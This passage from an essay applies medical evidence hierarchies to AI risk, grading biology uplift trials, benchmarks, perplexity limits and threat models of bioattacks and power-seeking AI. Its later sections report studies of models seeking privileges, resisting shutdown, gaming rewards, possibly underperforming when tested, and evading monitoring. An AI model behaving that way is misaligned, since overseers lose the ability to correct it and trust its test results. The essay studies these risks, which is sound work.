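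The strong thesis would require both a correlation and a mechanism to be established. The correlation is the main obstacle, because a catastrophe that has never happened provides no outcomes to compare. A capability test can show that the system helps with one step towards a pandemic, but this does not show that pandemics become more likely. Williamson's discussion of ECMO allows that a very well-understood mechanism could help establish the correlation. But doctors had seen many babies live and die with and without the machine, and there is no comparable record for an unprecedented disaster.

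Gillies's weak version would make little difference, since it relaxes the requirement for a mechanism but still requires a correlation. That made sense for smoking, where the statistics were excellent and the biology was incomplete. With an unprecedented AI hazard, people can usually describe a plausible route to harm but have no statistics on the harm itself. Wilde's compromise has the same limitation, because it also requires an established correlation at the outset. Under the EBM+ rule, the overall claim would be no more secure than the evidence that the risk actually rises, however detailed the threat model.

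Only the either-suffices view would clearly allow a threat model to establish the claim by itself before any catastrophe occurred. The goitre example indicates how good the threat model would have to be, since researchers had tested the uncertain steps separately and the remaining step followed from simple mechanics. A threat model that depends on what attackers will decide to do, or on whether defenders will notice in time, falls well short of that standard. Howick's conditions for good mechanistic reasoning would also require it to account for anything that might block the steps it describes.

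If a claim fails these tests, the system is not necessarily safe. The opposite claim, that releasing the system would not raise the risk, needs its own support, and a lack of past catastrophes provides little when the system is new. Claims about missing safeguards are even harder to classify. If someone says that a disaster happened because a developer left out a filter, the cause is an absence, and Williamson uses the word "normally" to exclude such cases.

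These versions all concern what it takes to establish a cause, but a risk can justify action long before anyone has established one. Suppose a careful assessor thinks there is a one in twenty chance that a system would substantially raise the risk of a deadly pandemic. Nobody has established that it would, but delaying its release could still be the right decision if the downsides of waiting are small compared with the possible loss of life. The Russo–Williamson thesis provides no threshold for how probable a danger must be to make such a precaution worthwhile.

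## Where do tests of AI capabilities fall in such a ranking?

Only some capability tests resemble clinical trials. Many do not compare groups of people, and the ones that do compare how well people perform a task, which does not directly measure harm. A medical reviewer would place these studies at several different levels of the hierarchy.

### What each kind of test compares

OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduced a benchmark of 100 tasks that measure how well AI agents interpret raw data from routine biology experiments. Benchmarks resemble laboratory assays. Counting the bacteria that survive an antibiotic in a dish can show that the drug kills bacteria, but not that patients who take it get better. Likewise, a benchmark shows what a system can produce, but not what people manage to do with it.

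Benchmark reports often compare a model's scores with those of human experts. For example, OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a commentary published by METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Measuring how much a model helps people requires comparing people who have it with similar people who don't, so the experts' scores are not a control group for that purpose, although they can look like one.

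NICE's hierarchies put laboratory studies on the lowest level or leave them out. These studies rank low more because of the question they address than because of their quality. A benchmark tests one link in a threat model, for instance whether a system can correctly advise a novice who is stuck at a particular step. In the terms of the Russo–Williamson thesis, both the benchmark result and the threat model are evidence of mechanism. A tested link is better than an untested one, but an evidence hierarchy gives no general reason to trust capability tests over threat models, because many capability tests would fall on the same low level.

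Red-teaming is closest to a case series, since the attackers collect examples of a system failing and have no comparison group. Doctors distrust case series as evidence that a treatment works because the patients might have recovered anyway. This worry mostly doesn't apply to red-teaming, because a single success is enough to show that a system can produce working instructions for something dangerous. A hundred failed attempts are much weaker evidence that it can't, because a more skilful attacker might succeed.

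Among tests of AI capabilities, only uplift trials belong near the top of the ranking. An uplift trial is an RCT that measures how much access to an AI system improves people's performance at a task. Nobody could ethically run one with an actual attack as the outcome, so even the best uplift trial measures a proxy for harm.

Some hazards can be tested without comparing groups of people. If the worry is that an AI system will break into computer networks by itself, a test in which it breaks into a realistic copy of a network comes close to observing the hazard directly. A control group also adds little when the outcome almost never happens without the intervention, which is why GRADE makes its exception for bowel perforations after colonoscopy. If no untrained person could carry out some laboratory procedure unaided, a handful who did it with AI would be convincing evidence that AI helped.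 But it is hard to know what people can do unaided. In the largest laboratory trial so far, more than half of the people without AI succeeded at one task that the organisers had expected to be hard for novices.

### Two studies of novices

Two teams have tested whether AI helps people with little experience of biology, and their results look very different. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices questions and problems from eight biology benchmarks to solve on a computer. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, put novices in a real laboratory for eight weeks, in a trial run by Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts.

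| | Zhang and colleagues | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Computer | Laboratory |
| Participants | 57 novices | 153 novices |
| Assignment | 47 at random; 10 alternated in a fixed order | All at random |
| Time | Up to 13 hours on the longest tasks | 39 sessions of four hours |
| Comparison | AI and the internet, or the internet alone | AI and the internet, or the internet alone |
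| Main result with AI | Over 17% accuracy | 5.2% completed the core tasks |
| Main result without AI | About 5% accuracy | 6.6% completed the core tasks |
| Ratio (95% interval) | Odds ratio 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) | Risk ratio 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

In the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to just over 17% with it, a large increase of roughly three and a half times. Zhang and colleagues describe novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, repeats this, but 4.16 is a ratio of odds, where odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the benchmark on which o3 had beaten most virologists, novices scored 0.277 with AI and 0.051 without it. Experts who had only the internet scored 0.222.

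The design was weaker than the phrase "uplift study" might suggest. The study randomly assigned 47 participants with technical backgrounds to work on coding problems with or without AI. The other ten, from fields such as English and philosophy, answered the written and multiple-choice questions, which make up six of the eight benchmarks. They alternated between working with and without AI, in a fixed order. This controls for differences in ability, since each person is compared with themselves, but a predictable order is a weaker safeguard than a random one. Much of the evidence also comes from only ten people.

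AI made no clear difference on one of the eight benchmarks, a long virology problem, where the average score was 0.534 with AI and 0.582 without. The researchers had given every participant the scientific paper containing the key method, which probably left AI with less to add. They had also accidentally omitted part of the instructions. Some participants found questions from two other benchmarks online. These flaws make the exact size of the overall effect doubtful, but the effect is so large that they are unlikely to explain all of it.

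The laboratory trial was closer to a good clinical trial. Hong and colleagues registered their plan in advance, and an independent statistician assigned 77 people to the AI group and 76 to the internet group. The participants, mostly undergraduates, worked without human guidance on five tasks: micropipetting, cell culture, molecular cloning, virus production and RNA quantification. The AI group could use the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without their safety filters. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

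The main outcome was completing cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Four people in the AI group and five in the internet group completed all three. AI did seem to help with cell culture, which 68.8% of the AI group completed, compared with 55.3% of the internet group (*p* = 0.059). The AI group also finished it about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the difference in cell culture was larger and statistically significant. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people reached the step in the AI group than in the internet group.

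These secondary results all suggest some benefit, but they deserve less confidence than the main one. The researchers made no correction for testing several outcomes, and an analysis restricted to people with good attendance loses some of randomisation's protection against bias. The intermediate steps are also not independent, because someone who reaches a late step has usually passed the earlier ones. Twenty-one favourable comparisons are therefore much weaker evidence than 21 separate experiments.

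The gap between the two results narrows when both are on the same scale. The control group's accuracy in the study by Zhang and colleagues was 5%, so their reported interval means that AI multiplied accuracy by between 2.4 and 5.3. Hong and colleagues pooled all five laboratory tasks in an unplanned analysis and estimated that AI would multiply success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The two ranges just overlap. The review still interprets the contrast as a sign that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work, which is plausible but hard to establish from two studies that differ in so many other ways.

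A popular explanation for the laboratory result is that the work depends on manual skill, which people can't learn from text. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues tested this explanation in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), using the participants' chat transcripts and notebooks. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right materials for molecular cloning. According to the notebooks, only 29 used a combination of materials and method in their last attempt that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded. Many of the others failed at a purely analytical step, and the models had often given wrong advice.

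The 29 may have been more able than the rest, so their success rate of 41% does not show how everyone would have done with better advice. But the reanalysis shows how one trial can provide both kinds of evidence that Russo and Williamson ask for. The counts of who succeeded are evidence about a correlation, and the transcripts are evidence about the mechanism behind success or failure. Knowing the mechanism helps with prediction, because better models could correct bad advice but may do little for poor manual skills.

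### Grading the laboratory trial

The Active Site trial is a good example of how to apply GRADE. Raters must first choose a question, because the same study can deserve different ratings for different questions. They might ask whether access to mid-2025 AI made novices like those in the trial more likely to complete the core tasks. The evidence comes from an RCT, so the rating starts at high.

Risk of bias gives little reason to lower the rating. The participants could not be blinded, because there is no placebo for a chatbot, but the assessors were, and the outcomes were mostly laboratory measurements. Thirteen people in the AI group and twelve in the internet group dropped out or missed too many sessions, and the main analysis counted them as failures. Four people in the internet group admitted to occasionally using AI, but leaving them out did not change the conclusions. An industry body,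 the Frontier Model Forum, helped fund the trial and had a seat on its advisory board, but the researchers had publicly registered the main outcome before they began.

Imprecision is the serious problem. Only nine people completed the core tasks, and moving two or three of them from one group to the other would have changed the apparent result. About 66 of every 1,000 novices would succeed without AI. With AI, the interval runs from about 50 fewer successes to about 107 more, so AI could be a substantial hindrance or a substantial help. GRADE allows raters to subtract one level for a serious problem and two for a very serious one. Subtracting two seems right here, which brings the rating down to low.

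The trial was so imprecise because the tasks were harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and outside forecasters had also guessed too high. At the actual rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success, so its null result is weak evidence against a moderate benefit.

The evidence is also indirect if the question is whether AI makes it more likely that a malicious novice could produce a dangerous virus. The participants were paid volunteers with no harmful aim, and the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain. The tasks used harmless stand-ins, and participants did each one separately, so nobody had to carry a project from beginning to end. Some of these differences could make the trial understate the danger and others could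 make it overstate it. Subtracting one more level for indirectness gives a rating of very low. A more lenient rater who took off one level for each problem would stop at low.

A very low rating means that the true effect could easily be quite different from the estimate, which is a reason for neither alarm nor reassurance. The rating would improve if the question were whether mid-2025 AI made novices five times as likely to succeed. The intervals from the main and pooled analyses both have an upper limit of 2.62, so a fivefold effect under these conditions is improbable, and the width of the intervals hardly matters for that question. The trial mainly provided evidence that very large effects are unlikely, and it also showed what novices can do unaided.

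### Hypothesis tests or descriptions?

People who run uplift trials disagree about what the trials are for. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) takes the stricter view. Its 33 guidelines draw on clinical trials as well as psychology, economics and software engineering. Researchers would register their plans, calculate the sample size in advance, monitor the control group for secret use of AI, and publish GRADE-style summaries. A new claim about the effects of AI would require *p* < 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05.

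Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, had already argued for almost the opposite, under the heading "Description over power". They ran a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory with ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Over two attempts, four of the five people with AI completed a three-day task, compared with three of the five without it. The researchers accept that these results are inconclusive. They think formal hypothesis testing makes little sense for uplift studies in general, because people vary too much in aptitude and motivation and the outcome is too hard to measure.

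They would rather have researchers watch closely and record each mistake at each stage. While preparing the pilot, they noticed that an early version of the AI kept telling volunteers to press a red button on machines that had none. Unlike a *p*-value, an observation like this shows how help from AI breaks down and where a safeguard might work, such as having models refuse to give instructions for particular equipment.

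Arithmetic supports their pessimism about sample sizes. If 6.6% of novices succeed without AI, as in the Active Site trial, and AI doubles that rate, a trial would need about 350 people per group for a 90% chance of detecting the difference with the test Hong and colleagues used. At the guidelines' stricter threshold, it would need nearly 700 per group. The Active Site trial had 153 people in total. It cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, according to the commentary from METR, whose author helped to run it. Four new frontier models came out during the trial.

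However, careful observation cannot replace a control group. Watching people struggle with bad advice from AI shows that it sometimes hinders them, but not whether they would have done better without it. Participants' impressions are also unreliable. During the Active Site trial, participants with AI came to think it was less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

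The two sides also agree on more than their slogans suggest. Romero-Severson and colleagues say that larger studies are better, other things being equal. They propose using a few big ones to find where AI helps, then building cheap benchmarks around those points. One of the 33 guidelines is to collect interviews, chat logs and screen recordings to understand mechanisms. A randomised trial that keeps detailed transcripts gives both sides most of what they want, as the reanalysis of the Active Site data shows. Nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves research, as their authors acknowledge.

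The main difficulty with the guidelines is the threshold for statistical significance. A strict threshold protects patients in a drug trial from treatments that don't work, but in a trial of a dangerous capability it favours the claim that the system is harmless, because a real effect will more often fail to reach significance. The guidelines also mention equivalence testing, in which researchers must show that the effect is below a limit they set beforehand. That method suits safety claims much better. A developer who says that a model gives novices no meaningful help would have to rule out any help above a stated amount, and a small, inconclusive trial would no longer count in the developer's favour.

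Control groups are also becoming harder to recruit. METR had found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down by about 20% in early 2025, and began a larger study that August. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that many programmers refused to take part in the larger study because they did not want to work without AI. The people who benefit most from AI were probably the most likely to refuse, so the study would have underestimated its effect.

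One solution is to compare two AI systems with each other, much as drug trials compare a new drug with an existing one when withholding treatment is not an option. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants to use either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6 to make a piece of software run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight. This design measures how much better one model is than another, but not how much either adds to what people can do alone. That is a considerable limitation for tests of dangerous capabilities, where the concern is what AI makes newly possible.

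### Benchmarks and perplexity as surrogate outcomes

Because trials are slow, developers will continue to rely mainly on benchmarks. Benchmark scores are what medicine calls a surrogate outcome, as extra heartbeats were when doctors judged heart drugs by their effect on them. A surrogate is trustworthy if changing it reliably changes the outcome that matters. A model's score on a biology benchmark is several steps removed from harm. In between are what people achieve with the model on a computer and what they then achieve in a laboratory.

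Some of a model's capability can be lost at each step between a benchmark and laboratory work. On a molecular biology benchmark, Zhang and colleagues found that AI models working alone scored 0.492, while novices using AI scored only 0.253, often because they failed to elicit the models' best answers. In the Active Site trial, which took place in a laboratory, the benefit was too small or too variable for Hong and colleagues to detect in the main outcome. As in the CAST trial, good results on a surrogate did not translate into the expected outcome. But CAST showed clearly that the drugs killed people, whereas the Active Site trial was too small to show that high benchmark scores are uninformative.

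A benchmark score is also not an upper limit on what people can do with a model. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, novices with AI scored 0.278 and the best model alone scored 0.211, although a few participants had found some of the questions online. Low scores are still useful if the benchmark tests something an attacker could not do without. A model that can't answer basic questions about a procedure is unlikely to guide anyone through it. Until recently, developers could use low scores on biology benchmarks to help rule out danger. Leading models now outperform experts on most of these benchmarks, so developers can no longer do this, and high scores do not establish that a model is dangerous.

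The commentary from METR therefore proposes running uplift trials about twice a year to check what benchmark scores mean, with benchmarks covering the models released in between. Trials would be "first among equals" and would not replace other evidence. The proposal depends on developers being able to tighten safeguards after release, which they can't do once anyone can download a model. The last step, from laboratory success to harm, would still rest on judgement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports a survey in which forecasters predicted that an outbreak caused by humans would be about twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold effect. Nobody can check that conversion from trial result to risk against outcomes, as cardiologists could by counting deaths.

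In late 2026 two leading developers publicly disputed a surrogate measure. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. They suggested measuring ability by perplexity, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026).

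Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each token it assigns a probability to every possible continuation. If it gave the *n* tokens that actually came next the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

perplexity = exp[−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*].

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, as if it were guessing at random among ten options each time. Lower perplexity is better. Perplexity takes little computation to measure, and it doesn't become too easy for models as quickly as most benchmarks do. Predicting text well also draws on a lot of knowledge, so it is reasonable to expect some connection between perplexity and ability.

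Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own figures on the measure and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also warned that limits based on it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks.

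These objections closely match the ways surrogates fail in medicine. The drugs in the CAST trial affected survival in a way that the extra heartbeats did not reflect. Similarly, reinforcement learning can make a model better at writing software or planning experiments without making it better at predicting text, so two models with the same perplexity might differ greatly in what they can do. The problem would get worse if perplexity became the basis for a legal or voluntary limit, because companies would have a reason to look for improvements that it doesn't reflect. Past data showing a close link between perplexity and ability would not rule this out, since companies built those models before they had that incentive.

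Both companies would be bound by the limits, so neither is a neutral judge of how to measure them. Medical researchers settle such arguments by checking across many trials whether treatments that improve a surrogate also improve the real outcome by a corresponding amount. AI researchers could do the same by plotting perplexity, or any benchmark score, against the results of uplift trials on successive generations of models, including models trained with very different amounts of reinforcement learning. The Active Site trial gives one rough point on that graph, for a mixture of models from 2025.

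## How sound is threat-model reasoning, judged as mechanistic evidence?

Benchmark scores and uplift trials bear on a catastrophe only if somebody can describe what would have to happen in between. A threat model is such a description, and it has the same form as the reasoning that once led doctors to expect heart drugs to save lives. Howick defines mechanistic reasoning as an inferential chain, or web, linking an intervention to an outcome patients care about through the mechanisms in between. In a threat model, the intervention is the release or use of an AI system, and the outcome is the harm. The mechanisms include laboratories, criminals, companies and governments as well as software.

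Howick also points out that even a true description of a mechanism is not yet evidence. The prediction that oestrogen would protect the heart, for instance, relied on reasoning through every step from swallowing the pill to a healthier heart. Similarly, an accurate account of how diseases spread supports no conclusion about an AI system until someone works out what the system changes at each step.

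### How chains fail

Howick thinks EBM has two good reasons to be cautious about such reasoning. One is that mechanisms are hard to identify. Every swallowed drug passes through the body's metabolism, and Howick reproduces part of a metabolic chart with 49 explanatory notes, some marking steps that are still unknown. So nobody can be sure what else a drug or its by-products will set off. The doctors whose heart drugs failed in the CAST trial had reasoned from only some of the relevant mechanisms.

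The other reason is that a familiar mechanism may behave unexpectedly when someone intervenes on it. In a paradoxical response, a drug has the opposite of its usual effect. Howick cites a list of 67 drugs that sometimes worsen the condition they are meant to treat. Drugs can also have effects nobody was looking for. In its first clinical trials, sildenafil did little for high blood pressure but produced erections, and it went on sale as Viagra.

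A mechanism can also work as described while another mechanism cancels its effect, which philosophers call masking. Parkkinen and colleagues discuss dalcetrapib, a drug that raises the ratio of "good" to "bad" cholesterol. There was arguably good mechanistic evidence that it would lower the risk of heart disease, but a randomised trial found no significant effect. Later genetic work suggested that the drug had helped one group of patients and harmed another.

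Both problems have counterparts in AI. Developers train language models on human ratings to make them behave better, but early experiments found what looks very much like a paradoxical response. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) reports that in these experiments, models with more of this training were more prone to flatter users and to express a desire to gain power and avoid shutdown.

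Masking is likely wherever AI helps defenders as well as attackers. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) put the extra harm from AI-assisted cyberattacks at about $68 billion a year, assuming AI doesn't help defenders. If defensive AI offset three quarters of the harm from the most common attacks, such as phishing, the figure would fall to about $31 billion. Anterola and colleagues describe their inputs as illustrative, so the size of the drop matters more here than either total.

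Howick does not conclude that doctors should ignore mechanisms. He proposes two conditions for good mechanistic reasoning:

- **No obvious gaps.** Researchers have identified the mechanisms that link the intervention to the outcome, and have established how those mechanisms behave under the intervention.
- **Allowance for chance and complexity.** The reasoning explicitly takes into account that mechanisms work only some of the time, and that several may operate at once and pull in different directions.

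He asks for knowledge that is "not incomplete", which is a weaker requirement than complete knowledge. In his view, the goitre treatment met both conditions because clinical studies had already covered every doubtful step. Few threat models have close to that much evidence for their doubtful steps.

### A novice with an AI system

In one widely discussed threat model, a person with little training uses AI to carry out a biological attack. Anterola and colleagues divide the attack into six stages. The table shows the attacker's main obstacle at each stage and what was known about AI's effect on it by July 2026.

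| Stage | Main barrier | AI's effect |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Information | Observed: leading models had nearly exhausted the standard test questions |
| Acquisition | Physical access and screening | Mostly inferred: OpenAI had tests but had not published its methods |
| Enhancement | Hands-on knowledge | Partly observed: models beat experts on written laboratory problems |
| Formulation | Hands-on knowledge | Mostly inferred: no agreed test |
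| Delivery | Physical and operational | Unknown: no specific test |
| Evasion | Screening, surveillance and investigation | Unknown: no specific test |

Researchers have mostly measured the stages where the obstacle is a lack of information, and there was never much doubt that AI could help there. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the best model in the comparison scored about 52%, more than twice the experts' score. There is less evidence about physical work, and it is less alarming. In the Active Site trial, AI did not clearly help participants complete the core laboratory tasks.

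Anthropic's trials with experts cover more of the chain than any other test. Participants' protocols scored 1.82 times as high with help from Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 times as high with help from Opus 4.5, just under the company's warning level of 2. The next model, Opus 4.6, seemed slightly less helpful. Anterola and colleagues note that Anthropic gave no confidence intervals, so both the rise and the dip may be noise. The dip could also have occurred because Opus 4.6 detected that it was being tested and gave less help than it could.

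Nobody has observed the whole chain. The modern record contains almost no successful sophisticated attacks, and nobody knows how many people would try if the work became easier. This threat model therefore fails Howick's condition about gaps, and the gaps fall at the stages that currently hold an attacker back. Those stages may not do so for long. Anterola and colleagues regard the protection from physical barriers as temporary, and they describe AI agents that assist with laboratory work in real time through smart glasses and robots.

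The model does better on complexity. Anterola and colleagues make the chance of success at each stage depend on the attacker's skill and on success at earlier stages, and they allow for alternative ways to complete acquisition and delivery. But their basic novice scenario involves a known agent, which an attacker might not need to enhance. In that case, counting enhancement as a required stage would make the attack look harder than it is.

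### An AI system that seeks power

The other threat model has no human attacker. In Hadshar's version, some AI systems become highly capable, develop goals that conflict with human goals, seek power to achieve their own goals, and permanently disempower humanity.

Much of the capability this requires is now observable. According to Anterola and colleagues, a British government institute tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026 on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. The model completed the whole attack in six of ten attempts, something the earlier Opus 4.6 had never done.

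Researchers have also seen AI systems pursue goals their designers did not intend. OpenAI trained an agent to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for hitting targets along the course. Instead of finishing the race, the agent went round in circles, repeatedly crashing and catching fire, because circling earned more points. This is a well-known case of specification gaming, where a system satisfies the letter of its instructions but not their purpose.

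When Hadshar wrote, the evidence that AI systems seek power was much weaker. There were no public examples of misaligned systems doing so, and the case rested mainly on theory. The theory, called instrumental convergence, is that staying in operation, acquiring resources and avoiding interference are useful for almost any goal. Mathematicians have proved that, for most reward functions, a version of this holds for agents that choose the best possible actions. Real systems are not perfect optimisers, so applying the theorem to them requires a further argument.

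Experiments have since begun to fill this gap. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that matter in threat models, such as deception and resistance to shutdown. Three of the authors judged whether each study really measured the property, whether it covered all of it, and whether the result would hold outside the experiment. They rated six properties "weakly plausible", meaning that the evidence points towards the property but has serious limitations. They rated autonomous replication "speculative" because two studies conflicted. They rated situational awareness (a model's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances) "weakly implausible", though a more lenient rater would have reversed that verdict.

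The review gave no study a good rating for whether its findings hold outside the experiment. In one study of self-preservation, the model could protect its goal only by doing something harmful. In another, the behaviour became much rarer when the researchers removed explicit information about the threat to the model's values. Such studies show that the mechanism can operate, but Howick's condition about gaps also requires knowing how it behaves in ordinary use. The review covers only systems available up to mid-2025, so its ratings may not apply to current systems.

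Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026), in *SysAdmin*, tried to test models in conditions closer to ordinary use. They gave seven leading models 2,800 routine tasks as administrators of a Linux computer and looked for actions the tasks didn't require, such as giving themselves extra privileges. In some conditions, they warned the model that it would be shut down if it failed too many tests. The estimated rate of power-seeking ranged from zero to about 5% across models. The method detected power-seeking every time models were explicitly told to seek power, so the low rates probably don't come from an insensitive measure. Specification gaming and resistance to changed goals were more common than power-seeking.

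A rate of a few per cent would be high for a system that performs millions of tasks, but taking an unneeded privilege is much less serious than escaping human control. Whether such behaviour would lead to permanent disempowerment is unknown, and depends on how well people monitor AI systems, how quickly they respond, and whether they could recover after temporarily losing control. These factors are mostly external to the AI system, so testing models provides little evidence about them.

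*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) proposes splitting the risk into three factors that researchers can measure separately: a misaligned motive, the capability to cause harm, and the ability to evade monitoring. The split helps researchers find out why a particular model is dangerous. But a model that is very good at evading monitoring may also hide its motives during a test, in which case the separate measurements would be wrong at the same time.

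Uuk and colleagues decline to combine their eight ratings into one. They explain that threat models treat the properties as necessary, but that nobody knows whether having all of them would be sufficient. Some may not even be necessary, since persuasion and replication look more like alternative ways to gain power than steps every system would have to take.

### The arithmetic of a chain

If an outcome requires *n* steps, its probability is

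P = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ,

where each *p* is the probability of that step given that all the earlier ones have happened. Five steps at 0.8 give 0.33, and five steps at 0.5 give 0.03. Two people who disagree only about whether each step is likely or a coin toss will therefore disagree tenfold about the outcome. It also follows that a story in which every step sounds likely can still be improbable as a whole.

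The formula is exact, but people often misapply it by estimating each step in isolation. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and pass each of five steps with probability 0.9, while the rest pass each with probability 0.1. The average probability of passing the first step is 0.5. Someone who assigns 0.5 to all five steps and multiplies will get 0.03. The correct answer is about 0.30, nearly ten times as high, because 90% of those who pass the first step are skilled and will probably pass the others.

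A chain also describes only one route. If there are three independent routes, each with a probability of 0.03, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.03)³ ≈ 0.09.

Modelling a single route and reporting 0.03 therefore understates the risk by a factor of three. The power-seeking model might omit a route in which no AI system ever gains control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humans could lose control through enough disruption by AI, without anything else gaining it. People might also gradually delegate decisions until they can no longer oversee them, a possibility that Uuk and colleagues leave outside their review.

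Dependence has the opposite effect on routes. If all three routes require the same rare skill, they will tend to succeed or fail together, and the combined probability may be barely above 0.03. Treating related steps as independent therefore usually makes a risk look too small, while treating related routes as independent makes it look too large. Leaving out a route also lowers the estimate, and leaving out a necessary step raises it. Multiplying many small numbers to show that a catastrophe is absurdly unlikely can be as serious a mistake as raising alarm on the basis of one vivid story.

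### Putting numbers on the links

Quantitative risk modelling is an attempt to do this arithmetic openly, using methods from industries such as nuclear power. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, published a six-step procedure in December 2025. Modellers choose representative scenarios, break each one into steps, and estimate the risk without AI. They then pick indicators of what AI can do, usually benchmarks, estimate how these affect each step, and combine the results. For deliberate misuse, the annual risk is

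number of attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × harm per success.

To connect a benchmark to the threat model, the modellers rank its tasks by difficulty, choose about five, and ask experts, for each one, how likely a step is to succeed if that task is the hardest an AI system can reliably do. For instance, they might ask how likely a criminal group with such a system is to develop a certain type of malware. Experts give a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence in the range. They can revise their answers after discussing them as a group.

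A computer then draws a value for each step from the experts' ranges, calculates the overall risk, and repeats this many times, which gives a spread of possible risks instead of a single number. In each calculation, it multiplies the probabilities of steps that must all succeed and uses the formula for alternative routes where any one would be enough.

With this method, one risk model can take experts up to a month of part-time work. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) reports a study of AI-assisted cyberattacks in which nine experts took part. Because of this workload, Murray and colleagues also use language models to simulate experts. How much to trust the probability estimates from either source is a separate question.

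Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to an expert reviewer, who objected to all three. This shows that the reviewer was paying attention, but not that the other nine figures were right. They admit that two methods can agree and both be wrong, and they hope to test the models by predicting the results of uplift trials in advance. That would be a real test of individual steps in the models, but not of the whole sequence.

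Murray and colleagues' treatment of unknown routes is harder to defend. Models of this kind normally include a "leak" term, the probability that the outcome happens in a way nobody has modelled. They acknowledge its importance but set it to zero for simplicity, in effect assuming that Howick's condition about gaps has been met. Adding a leak of 0.05 to the three routes above would raise the total from 0.09 to 0.13, so unknown routes would contribute more than any single known route. They also leave out the possibility that more people will attempt an attack as success becomes more likely. They recommend modelling extreme outcomes separately because their method probably underestimates them.

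Choosing how finely to divide a scenario involves a similar compromise. Narrow steps are easier to estimate and to match with benchmarks. But a detailed breakdown will leave out some of the many methods an expert can consider when judging a broad step, such as whether a hostile state could get into a network.

Anterola and colleagues applied the method to biological attacks but did not produce a numerical estimate. For cyberattacks, modellers can check parts of their estimates against records of real break-ins. For biological attacks, the frequency, the chance of success and the harm are all unobserved, and expert estimates of them can be refined but not validated. The exercise was still useful because it identified AI's effect on acquisition, formulation and delivery as the most important thing to measure, whereas another test of biological knowledge would add very little.

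### Is a threat model evidence at all?

Some critics would reject all of this as evidence. *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation*, an Effective Altruism Forum post clarified by its author in January 2026, contrasts evidence with opinions, intuitions and anecdotes. It argues that a story proves nothing about the world, since someone can always write another with a different ending, and that guessed numbers are still guesses after being run through a model. In the author's home city, for example, politicians' forecasts of a new railway's passengers and jobs are optimistic or pessimistic depending on whether they want it built.

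In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) applies a similar standard to predictions that superintelligent AI will destroy humanity. He compares each step in the argument with the record from 2023 to 2025 and finds that none of the required phenomena had occurred. He then divides AI risks into observable ones, such as job losses and biased decisions, and speculative ones, such as misaligned superintelligence. He wants governments to concentrate on the observable risks.

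Checking each link is the right procedure, but El Louadi's conclusion is too strong. A phenomenon's absence counts against a prediction only to the extent that the prediction implied it should have appeared by now. Hadshar notes that power-seeking may emerge only in systems more capable or more goal-directed than those of 2023. Part of El Louadi's evidence is also out of date. He called the models of 2025 narrow, and within five months a successor to one of them could carry out a long simulated network attack by itself.

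Commenters on the forum post replied that weak evidence is still evidence. One suggested heavily discounting highly uncertain estimates instead of treating them as worthless. This view has some support in medicine. The Oxford hierarchy ranks mechanistic reasoning last but does not exclude it, and Howick wants hierarchies to give it more weight when it meets his conditions. But Howick and the EBM+ group are arguing for a reform that most guideline writers have not adopted.

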